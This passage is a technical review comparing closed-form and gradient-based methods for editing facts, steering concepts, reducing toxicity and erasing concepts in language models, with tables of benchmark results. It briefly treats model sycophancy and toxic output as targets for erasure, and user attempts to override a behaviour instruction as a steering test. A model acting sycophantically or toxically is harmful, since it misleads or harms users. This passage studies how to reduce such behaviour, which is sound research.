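Closed-form editing solves a linear problem inside the network and relies on the remaining layers to turn that solution into the right output. Advocates of gradient descent consider this intermediate step unnecessary. An editor can directly define the loss to minimize, such as the negative log-probability of the new answer, and use backpropagation to compute its gradient with respect to any weight, through every nonlinear layer in between. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *DOW-KE* that "what is optimized must be exactly what is deployed."

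Fine-tuning performed worse than the closed-form methods in the original tests of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Advocates of gradient-based editing reply that the fine-tuning baseline in those tests was badly trained.

### What layer-by-layer formulas leave undone

MEMIT and AlphaEdit use gradient search to find a target change, then edit layers in turn so that each produces a share of it. Chen and colleagues measured the change AlphaEdit produced in Llama 3 8B and found that it fell about a third short of the target.

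Part of the intended change is lost in two ways. Each formula balances the new fact against old ones, so a layer writes less than its share, and later layers then dilute what it wrote and change its direction. Suppose that each layer supplies only half of what it should. Editing one layer then leaves half the change missing. If five layers are edited, the first should supply a fifth of the change but supplies a tenth, the second should supply a quarter of what remains but supplies an eighth, and so on. The missing part falls to 90, 79, 66, 49 and finally 25 per cent. Editing more layers therefore narrows the gap without closing it, which matches the measurements.

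It is less clear how much the gap matters. Nearly all of AlphaEdit's edits to LLaMA3 passed CounterFact's lenient test. Chen and colleagues explain that editors set a stronger target than necessary to leave a margin. When they multiplied every update by a constant, larger multiples improved efficacy and generalisation but reduced specificity, and the overall score was highest at 0.9, slightly below the original size. Enlarging the updates would have lowered the overall score, so if end-to-end training helps, it must do so by changing the update's content and its division among the layers.

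DOW-KE trains the updates of all edited layers together on the final loss. In tests on three models and two datasets, it had the best overall score and the best specificity in five of the six combinations. But it builds a preservation projection into the update, and the edit keys determine in advance which inputs the update can respond to. The result is therefore stronger evidence for training through the whole network than for dropping linear-algebraic methods.

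### Depth-first and breadth-first training

Gangadhar and Stratos, in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), had already shown that ordinary fine-tuning can compete with specialised editors after two small changes, one of which was to train on the probability of the answer given the prompt instead of the probability of the whole text. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a more general reason for the baselines' failure in how they were implemented. Existing implementations train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it passes over the whole set of facts many times and learns them together.

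A linear example shows why the order matters. Let W start at (0, 0), and suppose it should return 1 for the key (1, 0) and 0 for the key (1, 1). Training on the first fact alone gives (1, 0). Training on the second then gives (0.5, −0.5), which is right for the second key but returns only 0.5 for the first. Depth-first training stops here. A second pass over both facts raises the first output to 0.75, a third raises it to 0.875, and further passes converge to the pseudoinverse solution, (1, −1), which fits both facts exactly. The closed-form formulas have the same weakness when an editor applies them one fact at a time, as ROME does, which is why MEMIT solves for many facts together.

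To test the diagnosis, Yang and colleagues changed only the order of training and still updated on one example at a time. The table shows the results on ZsRE for FT-M, which fine-tunes one feed-forward block on the full answer, and AdaLoRA, which trains a low-rank change to the weights. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Before editing, it was 57.3 for LLaMA-3-8B, 44.8 for Mistral-7B and 58.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

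| Depth-first → breadth-first (%) | Efficacy | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| LLaMA, AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 |
| Mistral, FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| Mistral, AdaLoRA | 2.5 → 88.5 | 2.4 → 74.7 | 25.4 → 41.3 |
| Qwen, FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 |
| Qwen, AdaLoRA | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 |

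Training order has a very large effect on efficacy because learning later facts overwrites earlier ones. When the researchers split 1,000 facts into five groups and trained depth-first, the model learned each group well but lost much of it while learning later groups. Under breadth-first training, all five groups improved together.

The baselines had faults besides the order of training. Two others, FT-L and RoseLoRA, stayed near zero under both regimes. FT-L, a version of the capped fine-tuning in ROME's tests, learns only from the last token of each answer, and RoseLoRA allows too few weights to change. Breadth-first training also left FT-M's general ability far below that of the unedited models, and in Mistral made it slightly worse.

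### Larger batches and a better place to edit

An update computed from a single example reflects that example's peculiarities. Averaging the gradient over a batch cancels much of this noise. With larger batches, FT-M preserved general ability better than AdaLoRA. AdaLoRA gained little from them because its low-rank form already restricts the change. Larger batches also reduced generalisation somewhat, more for AdaLoRA than for FT-M.

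Yang and colleagues then asked which weights to train. The baselines used layers that had been chosen for locate-then-edit methods, which follow a different procedure. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of three models separately, each in five ways: the whole layer, all of its attention, all of its feed-forward block, or one of two matrices in that block. For LLaMA-3-8B this meant 160 runs, each on 1,000 ZsRE facts.

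Models could learn the facts through training at almost any location, which again suggests that successful editing is weak evidence of where a model stores knowledge. But edits generalised best in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and they generalised better when more of the layer could change. Models kept the most general ability when only one feed-forward matrix changed, particularly in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritised general ability because, they argued, extra training data can improve generalisation. They chose the second feed-forward matrix, which ROME also edits, at layer 22 of LLaMA and layer 6 of Qwen, and all of layer 23 in Mistral.

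The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, mini-batches and a chosen location in the model. It uses no projection, no stored covariance matrix and no explicit term to protect other facts.

### The comparison at 3,000 edits

Yang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with six other editors on 3,000 facts from each of three datasets. The models had to generate their answers without teacher forcing. Besides MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the table includes RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that predicts weight changes, and UltraEdit, which computes the changes with lightweight linear algebra. Each cell lists scores for efficacy, generalisation and general ability.

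| ZsRE (%) | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 19.8 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

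LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 percentage points. It kept general ability within about 3.5 points of the unedited model in every case. No other editor was consistent across the three models. AlphaEdit, for example, preserved LLaMA's general ability but ruined Mistral's and Qwen's.

Closed-form methods have done much better elsewhere. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B and measured an efficacy of 96.5 per cent for AlphaEdit and 95.5 for MEMIT, against 2.7 and 39.6 in the table. They studied edits made as a batch and used the field's standard measures, which are probably more lenient. Yang and colleagues tuned each method's batch size but otherwise kept its published settings, while they chose LocFT-BF's location separately for each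 model, using ZsRE and three of the five benchmarks in the final test. LocFT-BF used the same locations on the other two benchmarks, and its results there show that this selection cannot explain its whole advantage. But AlphaEdit's collapse on Qwen may be due more to the settings than to the formula.

A more serious omission is that Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of specificity. Benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K can reveal broad damage, but they seldom test facts closely related to an edited one. Plain fine-tuning damaged such facts in the ROME tests. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning can write thousands of facts without broadly damaging the model, but not that it leaves related facts unchanged.

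### Weak generalisation on CounterFact

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF again learned nearly every edit but often failed when the prompt changed.

| CounterFact, efficacy / generalisation (%) | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 71.9 / 48.5 | 37.8 / 28.2 | 68.4 / 40.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3 / 39.9 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 32.2 / 18.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.7 / 33.2 | 99.7 / 39.5 | 99.7 / 11.8 |
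| LocFT-BF with added prefixes | 99.6 / 50.9 | 99.5 / 49.7 | 99.7 / 44.9 |

The changed prompts in this test put unrelated text in front of the original question, such as another person's name before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays, so they are not true paraphrases. To make edits work on such prompts, MEMIT and AlphaEdit place random text before the prompt when they search for the target value. When Yang and colleagues did the same for LocFT-BF, using five random prefixes per fact, it overtook both methods.

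This rebuts the claim that fine-tuning is uniquely bad at generalising, but the result is still not good, since irrelevant words at the start of a prompt made about half of the edits fail. The score also depends on implementation details that have little to do with the method. A second implementation, in the library LlamaFactory, raised LLaMA's generalisation on CounterFact from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent without the prefixes. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level choices, such as averaging the loss over tokens instead of over examples.

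Training all the weights generalised better still, reaching 95.1 per cent on the same test, but LLaMA's general ability fell from 57.3 to 31.5, and Mistral's fell even more. Qwen's fell only from 58.5 to 53.5, and full fine-tuning on 3,000 ZsRE facts did not lower it. Restricting the edit to one location is therefore a sensible precaution, though it matters much more for some models than for others.

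### One hundred thousand edits

Yang and colleagues next increased the number of ZsRE edits from 3,000 to 100,000 in LLaMA and Qwen. Only RLEdit and UltraEdit were still worth comparing, and both badly damaged the models beyond 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF kept near-perfect efficacy and general ability, though its generalisation declined.

Model size was a smaller obstacle for gradient descent than for the closed-form methods, which need large covariance and projection matrices. Searching every layer of a 72-billion-parameter model would take too much compute, so the researchers reused the location from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen, either at the same layer number or at the same relative depth. Both choices worked. On 1,000 facts, efficacy stayed above 98 per cent from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but generalisation fell from 83.4 to 65.3 per cent when the layer number was kept the same.

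The largest run wrote 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8 per cent of the original prompts and 57.6 per cent of the rephrased ones, while its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. No closed-form method in this study edited nearly as many facts. But the gap between the original and rephrased prompts means that, for more than two in five facts, the model had learned an answer only to a particular wording.

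### When edits arrive one at a time

Breadth-first training requires all the facts in advance, but researchers who study sequential editing usually assume that facts arrive over time. By this standard, LocFT-BF's 100,000 edits are one large training set, and it is unfair to compare LocFT-BF with methods that see each fact once.

Yang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive strictly one by one in practice, and that breadth-first training can add new edits incrementally when they do. The first point is reasonable, because an organisation correcting a model can usually collect a week's corrections before applying them. They support the second point only by argument, and report no experiment in which batches arrive in turn and the model must retain the earlier edits.

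Two papers from 2026 show what happens without such precautions. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* applies up to 6,000 edits one at a time. Its fine-tuned baseline trains a small low-rank module for each fact and merges it into the model before the next fact arrives, and performance falls rapidly. This is depth-first training again, so the result confirms the diagnosis but does not test the proposed remedy. *More Edits, More Stable* supplies facts in batches of 100, up to 20,000 in total. Under these conditions, the performance of plain fine-tuning often collapses to near zero, but so does that of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so sequential arrival is a problem for both gradient-based and closed-form editing.

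The obvious remedy is to store the old edits and mix them into each new round of training, but this takes more memory and compute as edits accumulate. Closed-form methods have an advantage here. AlphaEdit's update needs only the matrix KₚKₚᵀ to represent the keys of all earlier edits, and the size of this matrix doesn't depend on the number of edits. Gradient descent on an output loss has no comparable summary, so it must use the examples themselves.

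### Training an edit to activations

Gradient descent can also train a small module that changes activations while the model's weights stay frozen. This approach is called representation fine-tuning, or ReFT. Its best-known form, LoReFT, replaces a row vector h with

h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ,

where the columns of W₂ are perpendicular and have length one. The term −hW₂W₂ᵀ is an orthogonal projection that deletes a few directions, and the rest writes new content into them. The form is linear algebra, but gradient descent chooses the directions and the content by their effect on the output.

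Yu and colleagues found that ReFT, which was not designed for facts, edits them poorly. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, its efficacy was 47.7 per cent, compared with 87.4 for AlphaEdit and 94.2 for ORE, their own version of ReFT. ORE adds a gate that learns to act only on the subject's tokens. It also uses principal component analysis to find directions that many similar prompts share, such as those common to all questions about capitals, and removes them from the target of each edit.

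The shared directions appear to cause interference. In a separate experiment, MEMIT succeeded on 86 per cent of unrelated facts but on only 71 per cent of French statements about capital cities, 64 per cent of Chinese ones and 56 per cent of a mixture. ORE had the best average score in both models and on both datasets, although Yu and colleagues concede that its soft constraints protect unrelated facts less well than edits to selected weights. On CounterFact in LLaMA, ORE's specificity was 83.1 per cent, above AlphaEdit's 67.3 but below MEMIT's 88.3.

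### Steering by a difference of means

For facts, both sides agree on the desired output and differ on how to write it. In steering, the choice between a formula and a search determines the vector itself. The usual closed-form recipe collects activations from texts with and without a concept, averages each group and subtracts:

w = mean of positives − mean of negatives.

The editor then adds w to the activations at a chosen strength. For two classes, w points in the same direction as the vector c that LEACE removes.

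The difference-of-means direction is optimal only in a narrow sense. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network trained on particle physics, describes it as the direction along which the means of the two classes lie farthest apart. This criterion doesn't account for individual examples, whose responses can be large but cancel in the average. The Fisher criterion, which also has a closed-form solution, separates the means while keeping the spread within each class small. Neither criterion takes the network's output into account.

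*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this omission harms performance. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters. Another language model wrote the texts containing each concept, and every method could use 144 labelled examples per concept. The benchmark tests detection and steering. In detection, the method scores unseen texts for the presence of the concept, and performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the intervention pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is their harmonic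 mean, so an answer that repeats "Golden Gate" and ignores the instruction scores zero.

The trained interventions differ in size. ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction. It trains this direction both to recognise the concept and to make the example responses more probable when the direction is added to the activations. LoReFT and LoRA both act at four layers. LoReFT learns four directions per layer, and LoRA learns a rank-four change to weight matrices.

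| Method | Computed by | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Gradient descent | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Gradient descent | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Gradient descent | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Formula | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Gradient descent | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Plain trained vector | Gradient descent | 0.912 | 0.026 |

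For detection, the closed-form method, difference of means, is among the top three, along with the probe and ReFT-r1. The differences among the three are not statistically significant. The task may be too easy to reveal a difference, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914.

For control, trained methods score much higher than closed-form ones. LoReFT and LoRA may do better partly because they have more capacity, but ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high as the difference of means, even though both add one direction at one layer. Wu, Arora and colleagues also varied the strength of each intervention. ReFT-r1 included the concept best at any given level of instruction-following, so its advantage does not depend on a favourable choice of strength.

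The bottom of the table shows that gradient descent helps only if the loss is right and the training works. The probe detects concepts almost perfectly but steers worse than the difference of means, as one would expect if the direction that detects a concept differs from the one that produces it. The plain trained vector ranks last even though its loss, the probability of the desired response, is suitable.

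### Better training for the same vector

That last failure turned out to be a training problem, much like the failure of depth-first fine-tuning. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single steering vector on the same kind of loss but varied its strength during training and searched carefully for good settings. The average score on the same four tasks rose from 0.026 to 0.650.

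They also introduced a different loss, RePS, which uses pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the response with the concept more probable than the ordinary one when the vector is added at a random positive strength, and does the reverse when the component along the vector is projected out of the activations. The same vector is therefore trained both to introduce the concept and to suppress it. The table averages results over the two layers tested in each Gemma 2 model. The Gemma 3 tests used a different set of concepts and longer answers, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

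| Steering score (0–2) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |
| One vector, BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| One vector, ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| One vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

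BiPO, an earlier preference-based loss, penalises departures from the original model and did worse than the difference of means. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this penalty prevents strong steering because the original model is very unlikely, for example, to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. The larger interventions, LoRA and LoReFT, did best in the smallest model but fell behind a single vector in the largest ones. They might do better with a more exhaustive search for settings, a step the closed-form method doesn't need.

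Prompting still performed better in the three larger models. Trained vectors were more clearly useful when a user tried to override an instruction to avoid some behaviour. In those cases, a RePS vector in Gemma 3 27B scored 0.73 for suppression, compared with 0.28 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it.

### When the formula is enough

Later studies mostly confirm that training gives better control. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, a classification used in education, and scores them as AxBench does. Its gradient-based method scored highest on five of the six levels. On "Understand" it scored 0.95, while contrastive activation addition, which averages differences between paired examples, scored 0.75. On "Evaluate" it led the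 next method by only 0.01.

The size of the advantage can depend on the answer quality required. In a supplementary test, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counts an AxBench result only if its fluency and instruction ratings both clear a threshold. When the threshold exceeds about 1.2 out of 2, steering effects shrink sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects. The paper argues that strict thresholds make methods harder to compare on AxBench, and it applies none in its main results. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, scored below the difference of means on AxBench, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that they can outperform simple baselines.

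*SwordBench* (2026) compares concept directions in vision models and finds that those optimised with logistic regression and support vector machines detect concepts best. They are especially useful where concepts often occur together, as smiling and lipstick might in photographs of faces, because training can reduce the influence of the other concept. In cleaner datasets, they risk fitting redundant features, and directions computed from simple statistics can represent the concept more faithfully.

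An editor can partly tell in advance whether a simple difference-of-means vector will be enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the two groups of activations separate well along the line between their means, which an editor can check with just a projection. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) builds on the same idea, using the geometry of the activations to predict which concepts will be hard to steer. It acknowledges that trained methods such as BiPO and RePS can achieve strong control, but notes that their training is more complex, they have extra settings, and they are less interpretable. When a concept's examples separate cleanly, the difference of means may give enough control to make training unnecessary.

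## The case for combining the two

Many editing methods already combine the two, as ROME does when it finds a value vector by gradient descent and then solves for the weights in closed form. Researchers who favour combined methods argue that the two techniques serve different purposes. The gradient measures how each weight or activation affects the output, which helps identify what to change. Linear algebra can limit that change by finding the directions that other information occupies and removing them from the update.

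### A projection and the first step of preference training

ProFS, the toxicity edit by Uppaal and colleagues, is closed-form, but its theory connects it to gradient descent. In every layer from a middle layer upwards, it projects the main directions of difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences out of the second feed-forward matrix. To find these directions, it removes the component along μ, the average non-toxic embedding, from every difference and then takes the top singular vectors of what remains. These are the directions along which the remaining differences are largest overall.

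In GPT-2, the tokens closest to μ are commas and words such as "the". The first two singular vectors correspond mostly to swear words, and the next two to topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues therefore model a toxic embedding xₜ and its non-toxic partner xₚ as

xₜ = aₜμ + Bf + c + uₜ and xₚ = aₚμ + c + uₚ,

where the columns of B are the toxic directions, f gives their strengths, c is the context that the sentences share, and uₜ and uₚ are noise. Subtracting xₚ from xₜ cancels c exactly. Removing the component along μ then leaves the toxic part and some noise.

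Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard way to train a model on such pairs. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[log π(yₚ)/π₀(yₚ) − log π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ)]),

where yₚ is the preferred output, yₜ is the toxic one, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained model and a frozen copy, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the toxic one.

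To compare DPO with ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues reduce the language model to a single matrix W, followed by a choice of token. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where w_y is the token's output embedding. The gradient of its log-probability is (w_y − w̄)xᵀ, where w̄ is the average output embedding, weighted by the model's predictions. Before training, both log ratios in the loss are zero, and the derivative of −log σ at zero is −½. The first gradient step therefore adds to W a multiple, ηβ/2 for step size η, of

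(wₚ − w̄ₚ)xₚᵀ − (wₜ − w̄ₜ)xₜᵀ.

Substituting the model for xₜ gives the term −(wₜ − w̄ₜ)(Bf)ᵀ, which reduces W's response to the toxic directions. But the step also contains terms in μ, the noise and the context c. The context term no longer cancels because it is multiplied by different output embeddings. A large dataset averages out some of the noise. ProFS removes the unwanted terms directly, so Uppaal and colleagues call it a denoised version of a single DPO step.

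The derivation is best read as an analogy because it leaves out a good deal. Real transformers have nonlinear layers, and DPO takes many steps, with pairs that the model already ranks correctly counting for less in later ones. The derivation also covers only one token. If both outputs follow the same prompt, xₚ and xₜ are identical at the first token, so there is no toxic difference between them. They differ only after the outputs diverge, and then the w̄ terms, which Uppaal and colleagues drop, no longer cancel. Finally, the toxic directions appear on the input side of W in this gradient, whereas ProFS filters W's output.

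An experiment on GPT-2 medium gives the analogy some support. Uppaal and colleagues computed DPO's first gradient for each feed-forward output matrix and measured the size of its projection onto ProFS's toxic directions, as a fraction of the gradient's size. With two directions out of 1,024, the fraction expected by chance is about 0.04. The measured fractions were clearly higher, especially in later layers and with more samples, but stayed below one half. DPO's first step therefore points partly towards the directions that ProFS deletes, though most of it lies outside them.

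### ProFS against DPO

Uppaal and colleagues gave ProFS 500 sentence pairs and DPO 2,000. They prompted each model with text chosen to provoke toxic output and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| Unedited / DPO / ProFS | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 |
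| Mistral 7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.2 / 14.0 / 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, using a quarter of the data. It also raised perplexity more than DPO in four of the five, so part of its lead may come from a stronger edit. In the four larger models, ProFS changed average accuracy on seven general tasks by less than one point. In GPT-2, ProFS lowered toxicity noticeably with 50 pairs, while DPO needed far more.

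Removing μ is essential. Without this step, toxicity in GPT-2 fell to 9.9 per cent, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. ProFS also depends on deleting a suitable number of singular vectors, which was two in GPT-2 and ten in the other models. Uppaal and colleagues chose this number by cross-validation, so the method still requires a small search, though one without gradient descent.

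Swapped labels barely affect ProFS. Swapping the two sentences in a pair changes their difference t to −t, but the singular vectors depend only on the sum of the products ttᵀ, which stays the same. Swaps do alter μ, the average of the sentences labelled non-toxic, but only slightly, because the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction. In GPT-2, ProFS worked about equally well with half the labels swapped, while DPO did worse. The same insensitivity means that ProFS makes nearly the same edit whichever sentence in each pair the editor prefers, so it can delete the difference between two kinds of text but cannot push the model towards one of them.

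The method also has uses beyond toxicity. After Mistral 7B was edited using 500 pairs of more and less helpful or harmless answers, a language-model judge preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for DPO.

### Nonlinear erasure: formulas first, then a search

LEACE gives two classes the same mean, but a nonlinear probe may still be able to separate them. For example, if one class takes the values −1 and 1 and the other takes −3 and 3, both means are zero but the absolute values differ. Earlier kernel methods computed many nonlinear functions of each representation and then erased the concept linearly from the results. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that this stops only probes that are linear in those functions. A probe that combines them nonlinearly can still detect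 the concept.

Obliviator instead tries to make the concept undetectable to an adversary who can apply any nonlinear function to the edited representation. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains an encoder by gradient descent to reduce the statistical dependence between the representation and the concept while keeping information needed for a task. It then refines the result with a constrained optimisation over nonlinear functions of the representation. Obliviator measures the dependence by applying randomly chosen nonlinear functions to the representation and computing their covariance with the labels. LEACE sets the same kind of covariance to zero, but Obliviator computes it after applying the nonlinear functions, so the condition is no longer a linear equation in the edit.

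*MANCE* uses formulas for the parts of the problem that have them. Its full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then projects out the two directions in which the covariance matrices of the two classes differ most. In the example above, this second projection would remove the difference in size. MANCE+ omits the second projection, and plain MANCE omits both.

After these projections, MANCE begins its search by training a small neural network to detect the concept in the edited representations. It then computes the gradient of the network's prediction for each representation. Following this gradient freely might produce a vector unlike any the model normally generates, and damage other information. To limit this, MANCE finds the nearest unedited representations, computes the main directions in which they vary, and projects the gradient onto those directions. If the neighbours vary only along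 the first axis, for example, a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0). MANCE also gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and limits each move to a tenth of their average distance. It makes 60 rounds of moves and retrains the network every eight rounds. MANCE thus uses formulas to set the local directions and the length of each move, and uses the search to find the network and the representations' path.

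The experiments cover 119 settings. Thirty-nine combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The other 80 use images of faces, with each of 40 attributes, such as "smiling", erased in turn. Each attribute accounts for two settings, one that measures damage to the five most closely correlated attributes and one that measures damage to the five least correlated. Leakage is the number of percentage points by which a new nonlinear probe beats a constant guess. Each method may lose only a fixed amount of accuracy on information it should preserve. The table gives the results for the 39 language-model settings, including how many were at chance, out of those where the method stayed within this limit.

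| Permitted loss (points) | Obliviator: leakage | Obliviator: at chance | MANCE++: leakage | MANCE++: at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 1.6 | 19 of 33 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 0.0 | 35 of 39 |

MANCE++ leads by about three to four points. Its mean at the strictest limit omits six settings in which it did too much damage. At that limit MANCE+ did slightly better, with a leakage of 1.4 points over 38 settings. The figures for Obliviator are less certain, because *MANCE* reports in another comparison that it stayed within the strictest limit in only 13 settings, all with zero leakage. In the tests on faces, which allowed a loss of one point on the most closely correlated attributes, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 19 of the 40 attributes and Obliviator for two.

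The search helps more for some concepts than for others. The two formulas alone removed sycophancy completely. The search reduced the leakage they left from 14.8 points to 1.0 for gender and from 11.5 to 0.2 for safety. Adding the search to older methods, with a permitted loss of one point, also reduced average leakage, from 19.1 points to 1.5 for LEACE and from 15.2 to 1.8 for INLP.

The tests probably make these results look better than they are. The paper chose the best round for each method on the same data it used to report the scores, which favours methods with many rounds to choose from. The probe that measured leakage had only 128 hidden units, while the detector inside MANCE had 512. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which proposes another trained eraser, warns that a weak probe underestimates leakage and uses a stronger one than the 100-unit network common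 in earlier work. The paper also credits the restriction to natural directions, because a version without it left 6 to 10 points of leakage. However, that version also lacked the limit on the length of each move, so either restriction could explain the difference.

### Refitting LEACE during training

A formula can also be part of the training loop. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* refits LEACE as the encoder changes. The formula supplies each projection, while gradient descent trains the encoder and the classifier that uses its output. An adversary, also trained by gradient descent, discourages the encoder from keeping nonlinear traces of the private attribute.

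In the main test, the receiver has to tell whether a face is smiling without learning the person's gender. With refitting, the classifier detected smiles with 86.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.7 per cent when LEACE was applied once to a finished encoder. On a second set of faces, where the task was gender and the private attribute was race, the figures were 75.6 and 52.7 per cent. Refitting did not hide gender better, however. In the main test, a linear probe identified gender with 53.8 per cent accuracy after refitting and 50.2 per cent after the single projection. Both are below the 58.0 per cent accuracy possible from knowing only whether the person is smiling.

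The ablation weakens the case further. With every privacy measure switched off, including LEACE, a nonlinear attacker scored 55.3 per cent at predicting gender, the same as against the full system, and the classifier detected smiles slightly more accurately. Even linear probes did no better against the versions without LEACE. The experiment shows that an encoder can learn its task while a changing projection filters its output, but not that the projection was needed to hide gender.

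### UltraEdit: one gradient, then a linear solve

For factual edits, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, replace the slow search for a target value with a single backward pass. For each fact, they record the hidden vector h at the answer's position in a chosen module, along with the gradient of the loss with respect to the module's output. They normalise both and use the negative gradient, suitably scaled, as the desired change v. With the hidden vectors as the rows of H and the desired changes as the rows of V, the update is

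Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV.

This is ridge regression with a penalty of one. In the running example, where the key (1, 1) should return 3 instead of 1, the negative gradient of half the squared error is 2, which equals the residual. If the scale factor is one, the formula gives an update of about (0.67, 0.67) and an output of 2.33. With the usual log-probability loss, the gradient gives the direction to move the output but not the distance, so the editor must set the scale. UltraEdit computes a gradient but takes no gradient descent steps, and it solves for the weight update in closed form.

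Gu and colleagues tested UltraEdit on 20,000 ZsRE edits, made in batches of 100. In LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 90.1 per cent for efficacy, 87.4 for generalisation and 49.5 for specificity. RLEdit scored 91.3, 89.7 and 41.9, and AlphaEdit 74.3, 67.9 and 22.9. In Mistral-7B, UltraEdit's efficacy was 85.3 per cent and RLEdit's was 72.6, while AlphaEdit failed completely. On a new benchmark, UltraEdit made two million edits to LLaMA-3-8B with an efficacy of 83.5 per cent. Gu and colleagues did not run the other methods at that scale.

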